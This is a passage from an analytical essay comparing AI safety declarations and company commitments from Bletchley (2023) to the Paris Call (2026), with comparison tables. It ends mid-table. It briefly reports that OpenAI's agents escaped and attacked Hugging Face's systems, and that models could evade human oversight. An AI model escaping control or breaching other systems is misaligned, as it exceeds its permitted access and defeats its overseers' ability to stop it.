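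They also described their own role more fully than governments had at Bletchley. They recognised that they were responsible for establishing frameworks for managing frontier risks, and that they had an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models developed in their own countries. They would work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks became severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. Developers would therefore help write the thresholds that applied to them, which is close to the drafting stage of co-regulation.

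The ministers did not define "meaningfully", set a baseline for measuring a model's help, or attach a consequence to crossing a threshold. Their frameworks were to cover "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, so a model that a company used only in its own laboratory could fall outside them. Because each government would promote evaluations of models built on its own territory, most of that work fell to the few states with leading developers.

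Even so, the Ministerial Statement is the most precise of the summit texts on frontier AI. Its section on safety is more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, so the decline in safety language began after Seoul. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes Seoul itself as a step away from frontier laboratories and towards the use of AI across the economy, and the ministers did write at length about small firms, public services and energy use.

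### Paris, 2025

President Macron wanted a different sort of summit, one that would convey optimism about AI instead of focusing on risk management, and would attract investment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. His government invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. The size of the meeting helped France to promote its AI industry but made consensus much harder. In his closing address, Macron spoke in favour of cutting red tape but also said that regulation was necessary for trustworthy AI, DW reported. His co-host, the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, called for "governance and standards" to manage the risks, according to The Wire.

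The Paris Statement has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and international cooperation. A group of founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, and the signatories backed a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs. They also welcomed an observatory on energy with the International Energy Agency.

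The signatories gave developers no tasks. They praised Bletchley and Seoul as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and took note of the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The words "frontier" and "threshold" do not appear in the text, although the Seoul ministers had hoped to bring threshold proposals to this meeting. "Risk" appears once, where the signatories say they will keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of the information people receive. Safety also appears in a list of topics for "global reflection", alongside gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. The main follow-up on governance was to happen at the United Nations, through a Global Dialogue and an international scientific panel.

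### New Delhi, 2026

India also opened the summit to the public. S. Krishnan, the senior official at its technology ministry, described this as a deliberate effort to democratise the event, and 300,000 people attended, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). India presented itself as the first host from the Global South and as a bridge to other developing countries. Time judged that the New Delhi summit, like the one in Paris, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for the host's AI industry as a place for diplomacy.

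The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) covers seven themes, including affordable computing, scientific research and skills. Under most of them, the signatories "take note of" a charter, platform or playbook, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that it exists without necessarily agreeing with it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

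Under the theme "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of "security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks" that enable innovation. They also recognise a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone may use. Industry therefore leads on the measures, and governments provide the policy frameworks. The text does not specify what the measures should achieve or who would detect a developer's failure to take any.

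As Bologa claims, the published text of the New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". It also does not contain "safe", "frontier", "developer" or "governance". The Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" or "risks" about 18 times and "safety" about a dozen times. But Bologa slightly misquotes the New Delhi text. She writes that "potential security aspects remain important", whereas the signatories wrote that "deepening our understanding" of those aspects remains important, which is a little weaker.

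The New Delhi text does not name any danger that security measures should guard against. This is a bigger change than the omission of the word "safety", which would not prove much by itself. "Security" can include some of the same concerns, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit.

| | Named risks | What it gives developers to do | What it gives states to do | Follow-up |
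|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration** | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation, bias and privacy | Ensure safety through testing and evaluation; be open about plans to reduce dangerous capabilities | Study risks together; write risk-based policies at home; build public expertise | Research network; another meeting in 2024 |
| **Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement** | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Take "particular responsibility" for safety; assess, prevent and remedy harm; work with states on thresholds | Set up frameworks; promote external evaluations; identify thresholds; link safety institutes | Threshold proposals before the French summit; final scientific report |
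| **Paris Statement** | Risks to information integrity; also concerns about inequality, jobs, energy and market concentration | Nothing new; earlier voluntary commitments noted | Support public-interest AI; study effects on work and energy | UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel; various other conferences |
| **New Delhi Declaration** | None; only "potential security aspects" | Nothing specific; "industry-led voluntary measures" recognised | Nothing specific; "appropriate policy frameworks" recognised | Cooperation towards "concrete actions", with no date or task |

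### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris

The British and American governments attended the Paris summit but declined to sign its declaration. The Law Gazette, a magazine for British lawyers, described their reasons as apparently contrary. This is more accurate than Bologa's account, which treats the decisions as a joint refusal over innovation and security.

Britain gave its reasons the same day. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Britain agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance". It also wanted the statement to address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street told reporters that the statement did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity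 and security’ concerns* (2025). Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, so the environmental language was probably not the reason it didn't sign.

Both complaints are accurate, but they concern what the statement left out. The Paris Statement does not mention national security, and its paragraph on governance lists topics without specifying who should do what about them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal to sign put Britain's reputation on AI safety at risk.

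Some suspected that Britain was following Washington. Downing Street denied it and said the decision was based on the national interest. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners. The official explanation became harder to accept in full a year after Paris, when Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains even less about global governance and still does not mention national security. Britain may have decided that a text with so little in it was harmless, or that signing was easier when the United States signed too, but the public record does not show which.

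The Law Gazette reported that the American government did not give its reasons for refusing. The closest thing to an explanation is the vice-president's speech at the summit, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025). Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that restrictions would unfairly benefit established companies, and that AI must stay free of ideological bias. The University of Oxford's expert comment, *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, took the point about established companies to be essentially about competition. In making that point, Vance was repeating the worry about regulatory capture on behalf of a government.

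The complaint about regulation does not explain very well why the Americans refused to sign the Paris Statement, which regulated nobody. Vance's examples were European laws, the Digital Services Act and the data protection rules (GDPR), which would have applied to American companies whether or not he signed. CSIS heard a more plausible account, that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, all of which are in the text. A year later, an American official criticised "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", which lends some support to the CSIS account.

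### Why the United States could endorse the New Delhi text

That official was Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who led the American delegation in India. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, told the other delegations: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said that governance must be local, and that international efforts of this kind either were purely symbolic or sacrificed national self-determination. Vance had taken a softer line in Paris, calling for international regulatory regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it. The United States then endorsed the declaration in India.

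The wording explains most of this. A government that rejects global governance could sign without contradicting itself, because the text does not propose any. The signatories promised to respect "national sovereignty", and nearly every initiative they mention is voluntary. The text also leaves out the features of the Paris Statement that reportedly bothered the Americans. It does not mention gender equality or linguistic diversity, and it treats energy as a matter of efficiency and affordable systems. It does not mention the United Nations either, even though the UN's new forum was due to meet five months later.

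The line about industry-led measures also resembles American domestic policy. Kratsios wanted rules specific to each sector and use of AI, and announced an initiative to develop "industry-led" standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. But he also said that both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks were necessary to earn the public's trust, and that a national law should aim to protect children and workers.

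Negotiators had settled the wording before the delegates arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February, more than a week before the leaders met. It already contains the phrase about industry-led voluntary measures, and the final text differs only in small corrections and the list of signatories. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration came out late on a Saturday, when most people had expected it on the Friday, but nobody seems to have changed the substance in the extra day. Because the draft was a revision, governments could have bargained over earlier versions, and the Americans may have asked for the wording or found that it suited them.

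Brookings finds the signature somewhat encouraging, as a sign that Washington may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation even while it opposes international rules. That is possible, but the signature is weak evidence for it, because the declaration requires nothing specific of any government. A willingness to share test results or admit foreign evaluators would be much stronger evidence.

### A retreat from safety, or a wider agenda

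Bologa reads the sequence of declarations as a retreat, in which governments shifted from treating AI as a hazard to contain to treating it as an asset to win. She argues that they secured broad support for the last text by asking little of its signatories. Others had felt the same after Paris. CSIS describes extreme disappointment among civil society groups that had been enthusiastic about Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris Statement, which it thought vague and unambitious, and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

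Another reading of the change is that most countries do not build frontier models, so access to AI may be more urgent for their governments than the safety policy of a laboratory in California. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, warned in a speech in Paris of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Brookings likewise attributes the new agenda to a widespread wish to take part in AI and a fear of exclusion. Kratsios went further, arguing that a focus on "speculative risks" itself isolates developing countries.

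The earlier declarations count against that stronger claim. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to catastrophic harm. Their ministers then signed the Seoul statement on biological weapons and loss of control. These texts also contained much about development. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, summarises the Bletchley Declaration as being about safety and equitable access. Developing countries had reason to want computing power and training in the later texts, but including them did not require removing mentions of the risks. Modi had asked for governance and standards in Paris, but the declaration from the summit his government hosted a year later contains neither word.

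The longer list of signatories in New Delhi could reflect a larger meeting rather than softer wording, because the summit hosts invited very different numbers of countries. The two countries that clearly signed in New Delhi but not in Paris were the United States and Britain, and neither is short of access to AI.

American politics probably account for a good part of the shift. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, then refused to sign in Paris three weeks after President Trump took office. Vance spoke there about keeping America's lead, and Kratsios described the administration's policy as a strategy for "winning the AI race". This fits the argument that governments dilute safety texts because of rivalry. But China, the main rival, signed at Bletchley, in Paris and in New Delhi, so rival governments can still sign the same text, and its wording depends heavily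 on who is in office.

The word "retreat" also applies only to what governments were prepared to sign together, not to everything they did. Brookings notes that scientists presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and that the American institute, under a new name, still convened an international network of similar bodies. Specialists continued safety work after it had largely gone from the leaders' texts, and they can write good tests without a declaration, though they cannot make companies take them.

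### Talks between states outside the series

After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits because this one had achieved so little. They preferred to concentrate on existing commitments, especially at the United Nations. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that UN members adopted in 2024. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to starting the dialogue.

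The Global Dialogue is open to every UN member, which solves one problem of the summit series, where the host decides which countries to invite. People in countries such as Kenya or Peru are at least represented by their governments. In Paris, Guterres presented the United Nations as an "inclusive, transparent and effective platform", and "inclusive" is the easiest of the three to defend. Nearly 200 governments have to accept the wording of anything the forum agrees, and it needs the cooperation of the states where the leading developers work. In Seoul the American government had joined other leaders in welcoming the talks that led to the Global Digital Compact, but by February 2026 Kratsios was criticising the Global Dialogue by name, as a forum that kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

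In September 2026, the United States and China made a much smaller, two-country agreement to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents. Such a channel lets one government quickly tell the other that something has gone wrong, such as an AI system attacking computers in the other country, before the other government mistakes an accident for a deliberate act. The two governments can use it without sharing a definition of frontier AI or a risk threshold. The arrangement also requires no authority above them, so it is compatible with Kratsios's rejection of global governance.

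Talks between the United States and China involve the two governments whose rules matter most to the race between developers. A channel for reporting incidents could give each side better evidence of how much harm accidents cause. As in the earlier example of two developers, that evidence could partly replace enforcement, though the channel would not make either government penalise a developer that skips safety tests. The benefit depends on each government honestly reporting its own side's accidents, including embarrassing ones.

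The smaller format disadvantages everyone else. If an American or Chinese system caused damage in Brazil, the Brazilian government would have no direct access to the channel and no say in what the two powers agreed to tell each other. It could raise the matter at the Global Dialogue, in which it participates, but neither power would have to respond there.

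## What companies signed, alone and together with governments

Companies made their more specific promises in separate texts, which governments announced at the summits or signed with the companies. The five main texts date from November 2023 to November 2026. They differ in who decides how much risk is acceptable, and in how much outsiders can learn about what a company did.

### Testing before release: the Bletchley arrangement

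On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held a smaller session with governments and AI companies about testing. The British government, as chair, then issued a statement of the outcome. Ten countries and the European Union backed it, including the United States, Japan and Singapore. So did Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration the day before but was not part of this arrangement.

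The participants agreed that both governments and developers should help test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. This went further than the Bletchley Declaration, which left testing mainly to developers. It also gave the new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States a role.

The arrangement left out most of what a tester would need to know. A state institute testing models against the hypothetical rule about biological weapons, for example, would want to know which models it could examine, for how long, and whether it would get a version without the usual refusals. The statement settled none of this, so a developer could give the institute two days with a finished product or two months with an early version, and say in either case that it had supported the arrangement.

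The participants also did not say what should happen after a bad test result. Governments gained a part in testing but no power to delay a release, so a developer that disagreed with an institute's findings could still release its model. The host wrote the statement and listed the companies as participants, but they did not sign anything.

### The Seoul commitments, step by step

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were much more detailed. The British and South Korean governments announced them on the first day of the Seoul summit, and the UK government published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Sixteen companies initially agreed to them, including OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. The UK government had added more names by 7 February 2025.

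It is not clear who drafted the text. AGORA (2024), an archive of AI laws and policies, holds a copy under the same title and lists it as a private company's proposal, but a second editor had not yet reviewed the entry.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework would show how the company was meeting eight commitments, grouped under three outcomes.

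| Outcome | What the company promises | What outsiders may contribute or learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Managing risk** | I. Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | The company should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including any by its home government |
| | II. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them | "Trusted actors" should have input, including the home government "as appropriate" |
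| | III. Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | — |
| | IV. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and proceed only if the remaining risk is below it | — |
| | V. Keep investing in better ways to do all this | The company will take account of international standards and good practice |
| **Accountability** | VI. Keep to the first five commitments, and assign staff and resources to them | — |
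| **Transparency** | VII. Publish how it is carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets | The home government and other trusted actors should get more detail, "as appropriate" |
| | VIII. Explain how outsiders help to assess its models, its framework and its adherence to the framework | Any role is possible, including none |

The companies also said they would follow current good practice, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by their own staff and by outsiders. They would protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), encourage outsiders to report flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated sound and images.

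The strongest promise is in the fourth commitment, under which a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot find safeguards that keep the model's risks below the company's thresholds. Keeping this promise could mean abandoning a very expensive product.

An example with invented numbers shows how it would work. A company gives novices a harmless task that requires the same skills as making a pathogen. With only the internet, they complete 10% of the steps. The company sets its threshold at 40%. With an unprotected version of the new model, the novices complete 55%, so the company adds a filter that blocks dangerous questions. The figure falls to 30%, and the company may release the model. If the filter had only cut the figure to 45%, the company would have had to improve its safeguards or hold the model back.

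The Seoul ministers wanted testers to assess models before anyone adds safeguards, so they might have judged this model differently. Without its filter, it scored 55%, well over the threshold. The company commitments allow thresholds based on risk either before or after safeguards. A threshold for the risk that remains after safeguards is reasonable while the filter works, but if users find a way around the filter a month after release, the 30% score measured with it will have been misleading.

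In another respect, the companies promised more than the ministers, whose frameworks covered models already available to customers or the public. The companies' commitments also covered development, so a company could breach them by developing a dangerous model it never released.

### Who draws the line

In the example, the company chose the 40% figure, and its home government could give an opinion if the company thought that appropriate. The commitments define the home government as that of the country where the company is headquartered, so OpenAI would consult the US government and Zhipu.ai the Chinese government. The governments of Kenya and Peru would have no particular claim to be consulted, although their citizens might face the same pathogen.

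The thresholds should also align with any relevant international agreements that a company's home government has joined. But governments had not agreed on a risk threshold for AI models, so this requirement left the companies largely free to set their own.

A company can also change the threshold later, which changes how demanding its promise to stop is. The signatories wrote that their approaches "may evolve" and promised to publish updates with their reasons. If the company in the example raised its threshold from 40% to 60% just before a release and explained why, it would be hard to show that it had broken the commitments.

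The promise still has some value. A company has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations it would find intolerable. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A journalist, a rival or an official can then argue that 40% is too high, which nobody outside the company could do while the figure was private. A written threshold also gives the company's own safety staff something to cite when a colleague wants to launch soon.

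Such pressure may be too weak in a race. In the earlier example of two developers, a developer gained 2 by skipping a test when its rival tested. The Seoul text adds no fine, so the promise would deter a developer from skipping only if someone would notice and the embarrassment outweighed that gain. None of the eight commitments gives an outside body the right to inspect a company's records, so outsiders must rely largely on what the company publishes and any access it chooses to grant.

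Governments convened the companies in Seoul and announced what the companies had agreed, but the companies still decided how much risk to accept. Outsiders could have compared the companies' thresholds with thresholds proposed by ministers, but the Paris Statement contained no such proposals.

### New Delhi: usage data and languages

Companies made quite different promises in New Delhi in February 2026. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the two voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on behalf of the signatories, which were large international developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam AI.

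In one commitment, companies agreed to share anonymised, aggregated statistics on how people use their systems, to help governments study the effects on jobs and skills. Developers can see, for instance, whether accountants are using a chatbot to check their work or to do all of it, which a labour ministry would struggle to learn from a survey.

The other promise was to improve the testing of AI systems in more languages and cultural settings, particularly in developing countries. A model that scores well on questions in English may still answer poorly when a farmer in Maharashtra asks about crop disease in Marathi.

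Such tests could have some safety value, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language. But the word "frontier" in the title of the New Delhi commitments describes the signatories more than the risks they promised to manage, since the commitments contain no risk thresholds and no conditions under which a company would hold back a model.

The companies also had commercial reasons to keep these promises. Developers collect usage statistics anyway, and a model that works well in Marathi will attract more customers in Maharashtra. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, this is nearer to a coordination problem than to a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping these promises would be only weak evidence that the companies would keep one that delayed a launch.

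### The White House accord

The American accord of 29 September 2026 again addressed dangerous capabilities. President Trump signed it with executives from six companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The White House calls it an accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

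Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
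3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) correctly describes the accord as voluntary. The signatories accepted only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Republic World's claim that the document "mandates" the layers is therefore too strong. Many headlines called the accord "morally binding", but that phrase adds no legal obligation.

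The companies in Washington went further than those in Seoul in some respects. They committed to having an external auditor, whereas the Seoul companies said they would consider outside evaluations as appropriate. They also specified who in the company must be told bad news. A safety team that reports only to the head of product may have its warnings ignored, while a board committee can question the chief executive. The committee's power will vary between companies, however. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so directors who opposed him could not count on shareholders to back them.

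The external auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs its filter to stop 80% of dangerous biological questions. If the filter does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended, although one dangerous question in five still gets an answer. The four layers do not include a risk threshold, so the auditor has no agreed level of safety to compare the result with.

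The company also chooses its auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two auditors could therefore examine similar models in different ways and reach results that nobody can compare. The reports go to the board committee. The system is supposed to give customers and the public confidence, but its four layers do not require the company to show them the findings.

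Trump's signature is the oddest feature of the accord, because none of the four layers gives the government anything to do. The accord is self-regulation, in which the companies will meet regularly to write standards and good practices as their models become more capable. Of the five jobs, the president did the convening, the companies took on the writing, the testing and the checking, with auditors they choose themselves, and nobody took on enforcement.

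The regular meetings also raise the question of competition law again, though less sharply than a joint delay would, because the four layers do not limit the pace of development. Amodei had called for a slower pace earlier the same month, but the document he signed in Washington concerns how carefully each company monitors its models.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers in Paris and by video. They considered a text that set tasks for both governments and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as the first signatories, and others may still join.

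OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Some of the other companies build systems that would not count as frontier AI under Britain's 2023 definition. Black Forest Labs makes image generators and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, so promises about frontier models require little of them.

#### Evaluation and a public repository

Policymakers, researchers and developers jointly promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to cover misuse, especially for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control. Governments named most of these dangers at Bletchley and in Seoul, then dropped them from the declarations in Paris and New Delhi.

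Common technical standards and test methods would support the framework. The signatories think the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links state testing bodies, could help make results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. But governments may not all want the same framework. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who took part in the meeting, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

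The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could include red-teaming protocols, benchmarks, risk assessments and stress-test results. Global News suggests that this would be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own models.

If two developers ran the same biological test and published the scores in the same form, a small country without a testing institute could compare their models and see whether a developer's next model was more dangerous than its last. No earlier company text made such comparisons possible. The Seoul signatories promised to publish information about their work, but each could choose which tests to run and how to report them.

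The repository's weakness is that it is limited to "non-sensitive" material. A detailed account of how a model helped novices make a pathogen would be dangerous to publish, so the repository may contain the least information about the most serious risks. A developer might also call a result sensitive because it is embarrassing. The problem would be smaller if a state institute saw the complete results and confirmed that the public summary was fair.

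#### What developers promise

According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers of advanced models undertake to do four things:

- tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- let qualified independent experts evaluate the models;
- establish mechanisms for shutting the models down;
- strengthen their internal oversight.

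Much of this repeats earlier commitments. Companies had promised in Seoul to report capabilities and limitations, and in Washington to bring in outside evaluators and strengthen internal oversight. The shutdown mechanisms are more distinctive, and they respond to a real problem, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July showed.

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, if it notices the trouble in time and the model has not copied itself elsewhere, but it cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs both release models that users can run on their own machines, so a shutdown mechanism for those models would have to be something else, perhaps a way of stopping further downloads. A developer also needs a rule for when to shut a model down. Without one, executives who want to keep a profitable service running would decide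 whether an incident was serious enough to stop it.

#### What governments promise

Policymakers undertake to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. ABC Color reports that the aims are to protect victims and to give companies legal certainty. These aims can conflict. For example, policymakers could keep their promise either by making developers pay for all the harm their models cause or by limiting every payment to $100 million, since both rules would be clear. The limit would suit companies much better, but it would weaken liability in the cases where damage was greatest.

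Governments also plan to provide secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of reprisals. This may be one of the more useful provisions, because employees may know things that outside evaluators cannot see, and the earlier texts mostly left companies to check their own compliance. The channels will still need officials who can investigate reports, and a law that stops employers from dismissing whistleblowers.

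#### Incident alerts

All the signatories promise better early warning and reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control. They will also study whether to create a mechanism for international cooperation. Two of the signatories, OpenAI and Hugging Face, were involved in such an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems.

Three weeks after Canada signed, its government disclosed that intruders had entered its networks, apparently with the help of AI tools. It then confirmed that they had stolen information and that the defence and foreign ministries were among the departments affected, according to ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026). An early-warning system could help in a case like this if the tool's developer had joined it, noticed the misuse and knew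 whom to call. The system would also need to define a serious incident and set a time limit for reporting one.

#### Whose standards

In the most ambitious sentence of the Paris Call, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that the responsible national authorities have set or recognised. Those authorities would oversee compliance throughout a model's life, with support from independent evaluators.

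On paper, the Paris Call moves the decision about acceptable risk from companies to states. In Seoul, companies set thresholds after hearing from governments, and in Washington they agreed to meet and write the standards. Under the Paris Call, a standard counts when a public authority has established or recognised it. Because an authority can recognise a standard that industry wrote, the arrangement comes close to co-regulation. The signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also agreed on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework".

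In practice, the sentence depends on authorities that have standards and the staff to apply them. The home governments of Mistral AI and Cohere signed the same text and could be expected to act on it. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, did not sign. A European authority could still set conditions for selling these American companies' models in Europe, but it would have less influence over a model trained and used only in the United States.

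The wording also leaves unclear who must do what. The "we" who are to ensure strict compliance include Microsoft, the government of Bahrain and Ifri, a French research institute that has no power to make Microsoft comply.

### Is the Paris Call a first?

Before the Paris Call, companies from several continents made joint promises in Seoul about severe risks from frontier models, and two governments announced them. ABC Color reports that the French presidency claimed the Paris Call was the first to bring together commitments from AI companies to promote an international and coordinated response to the risks of the most advanced models. Given the Seoul promises, the claim as reported is too broad. The Paris Call names the Seoul commitments among the efforts that laid its groundwork, along with the Hiroshima process, a 2023 G7 initiative that produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers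 of advanced AI.

Governments and companies had endorsed the same AI safety text before. Both had backed the Bletchley testing arrangement, and Trump and six executives had signed the White House accord in September. Macron had also used this format outside AI. States, companies and civil society groups supported his 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace security, and the 2019 Christchurch Call on terrorist content online contained separate commitments for governments and internet companies.

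Of the five texts, only the Paris Call both was signed by several governments, companies from different countries and civil society groups, and assigns tasks to governments as well as developers. The White House accord involved only one government and gave it no task. In Seoul, the companies made the promises, while the governments adopted separate texts.

Macron also wrote on the day of the meeting that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on independent evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers. The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States is not a signatory (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

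### No timetable and no penalties

Under the Seoul commitments, companies had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, so anyone could check then which had done so. Libnanews found no implementation timetable or penalties in the French presidency's announcement of the Paris Call. If there is no deadline, a signatory that has contributed nothing to the repository after a year can say it is still working on it.

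The Paris Call also lacks the shared limits on risk that the Seoul ministers had wanted. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak, and BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that the promises would not work without regulators to follow them up. His criticism is fair, particularly of the sentence on national standards, which makes little sense without a regulator.

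The Paris Call has a modest official status, and the Dutch government files it as a "diplomatic statement". Its official copies also differ slightly. In the Élysée version, the participants saw an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the version from the Prime Minister of Canada leaves out verification. The difference probably has no practical effect, because the word appears in a summary of the discussion and not in a promise. But the text most lacks verification, meaning a check on whether signatories did what they said.

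Some follow-up may come through other meetings. On 2 December, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said the next six months would be essential to showing whether the main AI powers could agree on safety measures, ABC Color reports. That period ends shortly before the Geneva summit. Carney said Canada would work through the G7, the G20 and smaller coalitions, and welcomed Britain's plan to make AI safety a priority of its G20 presidency in 2027. He acknowledged that the American government took a different position, though OpenAI and Anthropic supported such initiatives.

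Suppose one of those two companies wants to release a model on Monday and an official wants six more weeks of testing. Under the Seoul commitments, the company compares the model with its own threshold and decides. Under the White House accord, an auditor and a board committee may raise concerns inside the company, but the official has no role. Under the Paris Call, the official could cite a national standard that requires the longer test, if one exists. To stop the release, the official would still need a power under national law.

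| Text | Drafted or issued by | Who backed it | Jobs assigned | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley testing arrangement**, November 2023 | British government, as chair | Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies; no signatures | Governments and developers test models before and after release | None specified |
| **Frontier AI Safety Commitments**, May 2024 | Announced by the British and South Korean governments; drafter unclear | 16 companies at first, more later | Companies set thresholds, test models, add safeguards and hold back models that remain too dangerous; home governments may advise | Published safety frameworks; more detail for home governments "as appropriate" |
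| **New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments**, February 2026 | Announced by the Indian government | International and Indian AI companies | Companies share usage statistics and improve multilingual testing | No outside checker |
| **White House accord**, September 2026 | Issued by the White House; drafter unclear | The US president and six companies | Companies run controls, hire auditors and write standards; none of the four layers gives government a task | External auditor of the company's choice, reporting to a board committee |
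| **Paris Call**, November 2026 | Issued by the French presidency after a meeting it hosted | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups at first | Governments set or recognise standards, clarify liability and protect whistleblowers; developers disclose risks, admit evaluators and build shutdown mechanisms; researchers help write the common framework | Independent evaluation, a public repository, whistleblower channels and national oversight, with no timetable |

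## Who took part, who signed and who was left out

The host of a summit decides whom to invite, and the guests decide whether to sign. Both choices are relevant to who should lead. A norm has little democratic legitimacy in countries that were not represented at the meeting, and little reach if the leading developers or their home governments stay away.

The table below uses guest lists, signatory lists and figures from the hosts and press. A dash means these sources give no number.

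| Meeting | Governments attending | Governments signing | Companies attending | Companies signing | Civil society and academic bodies | Total attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
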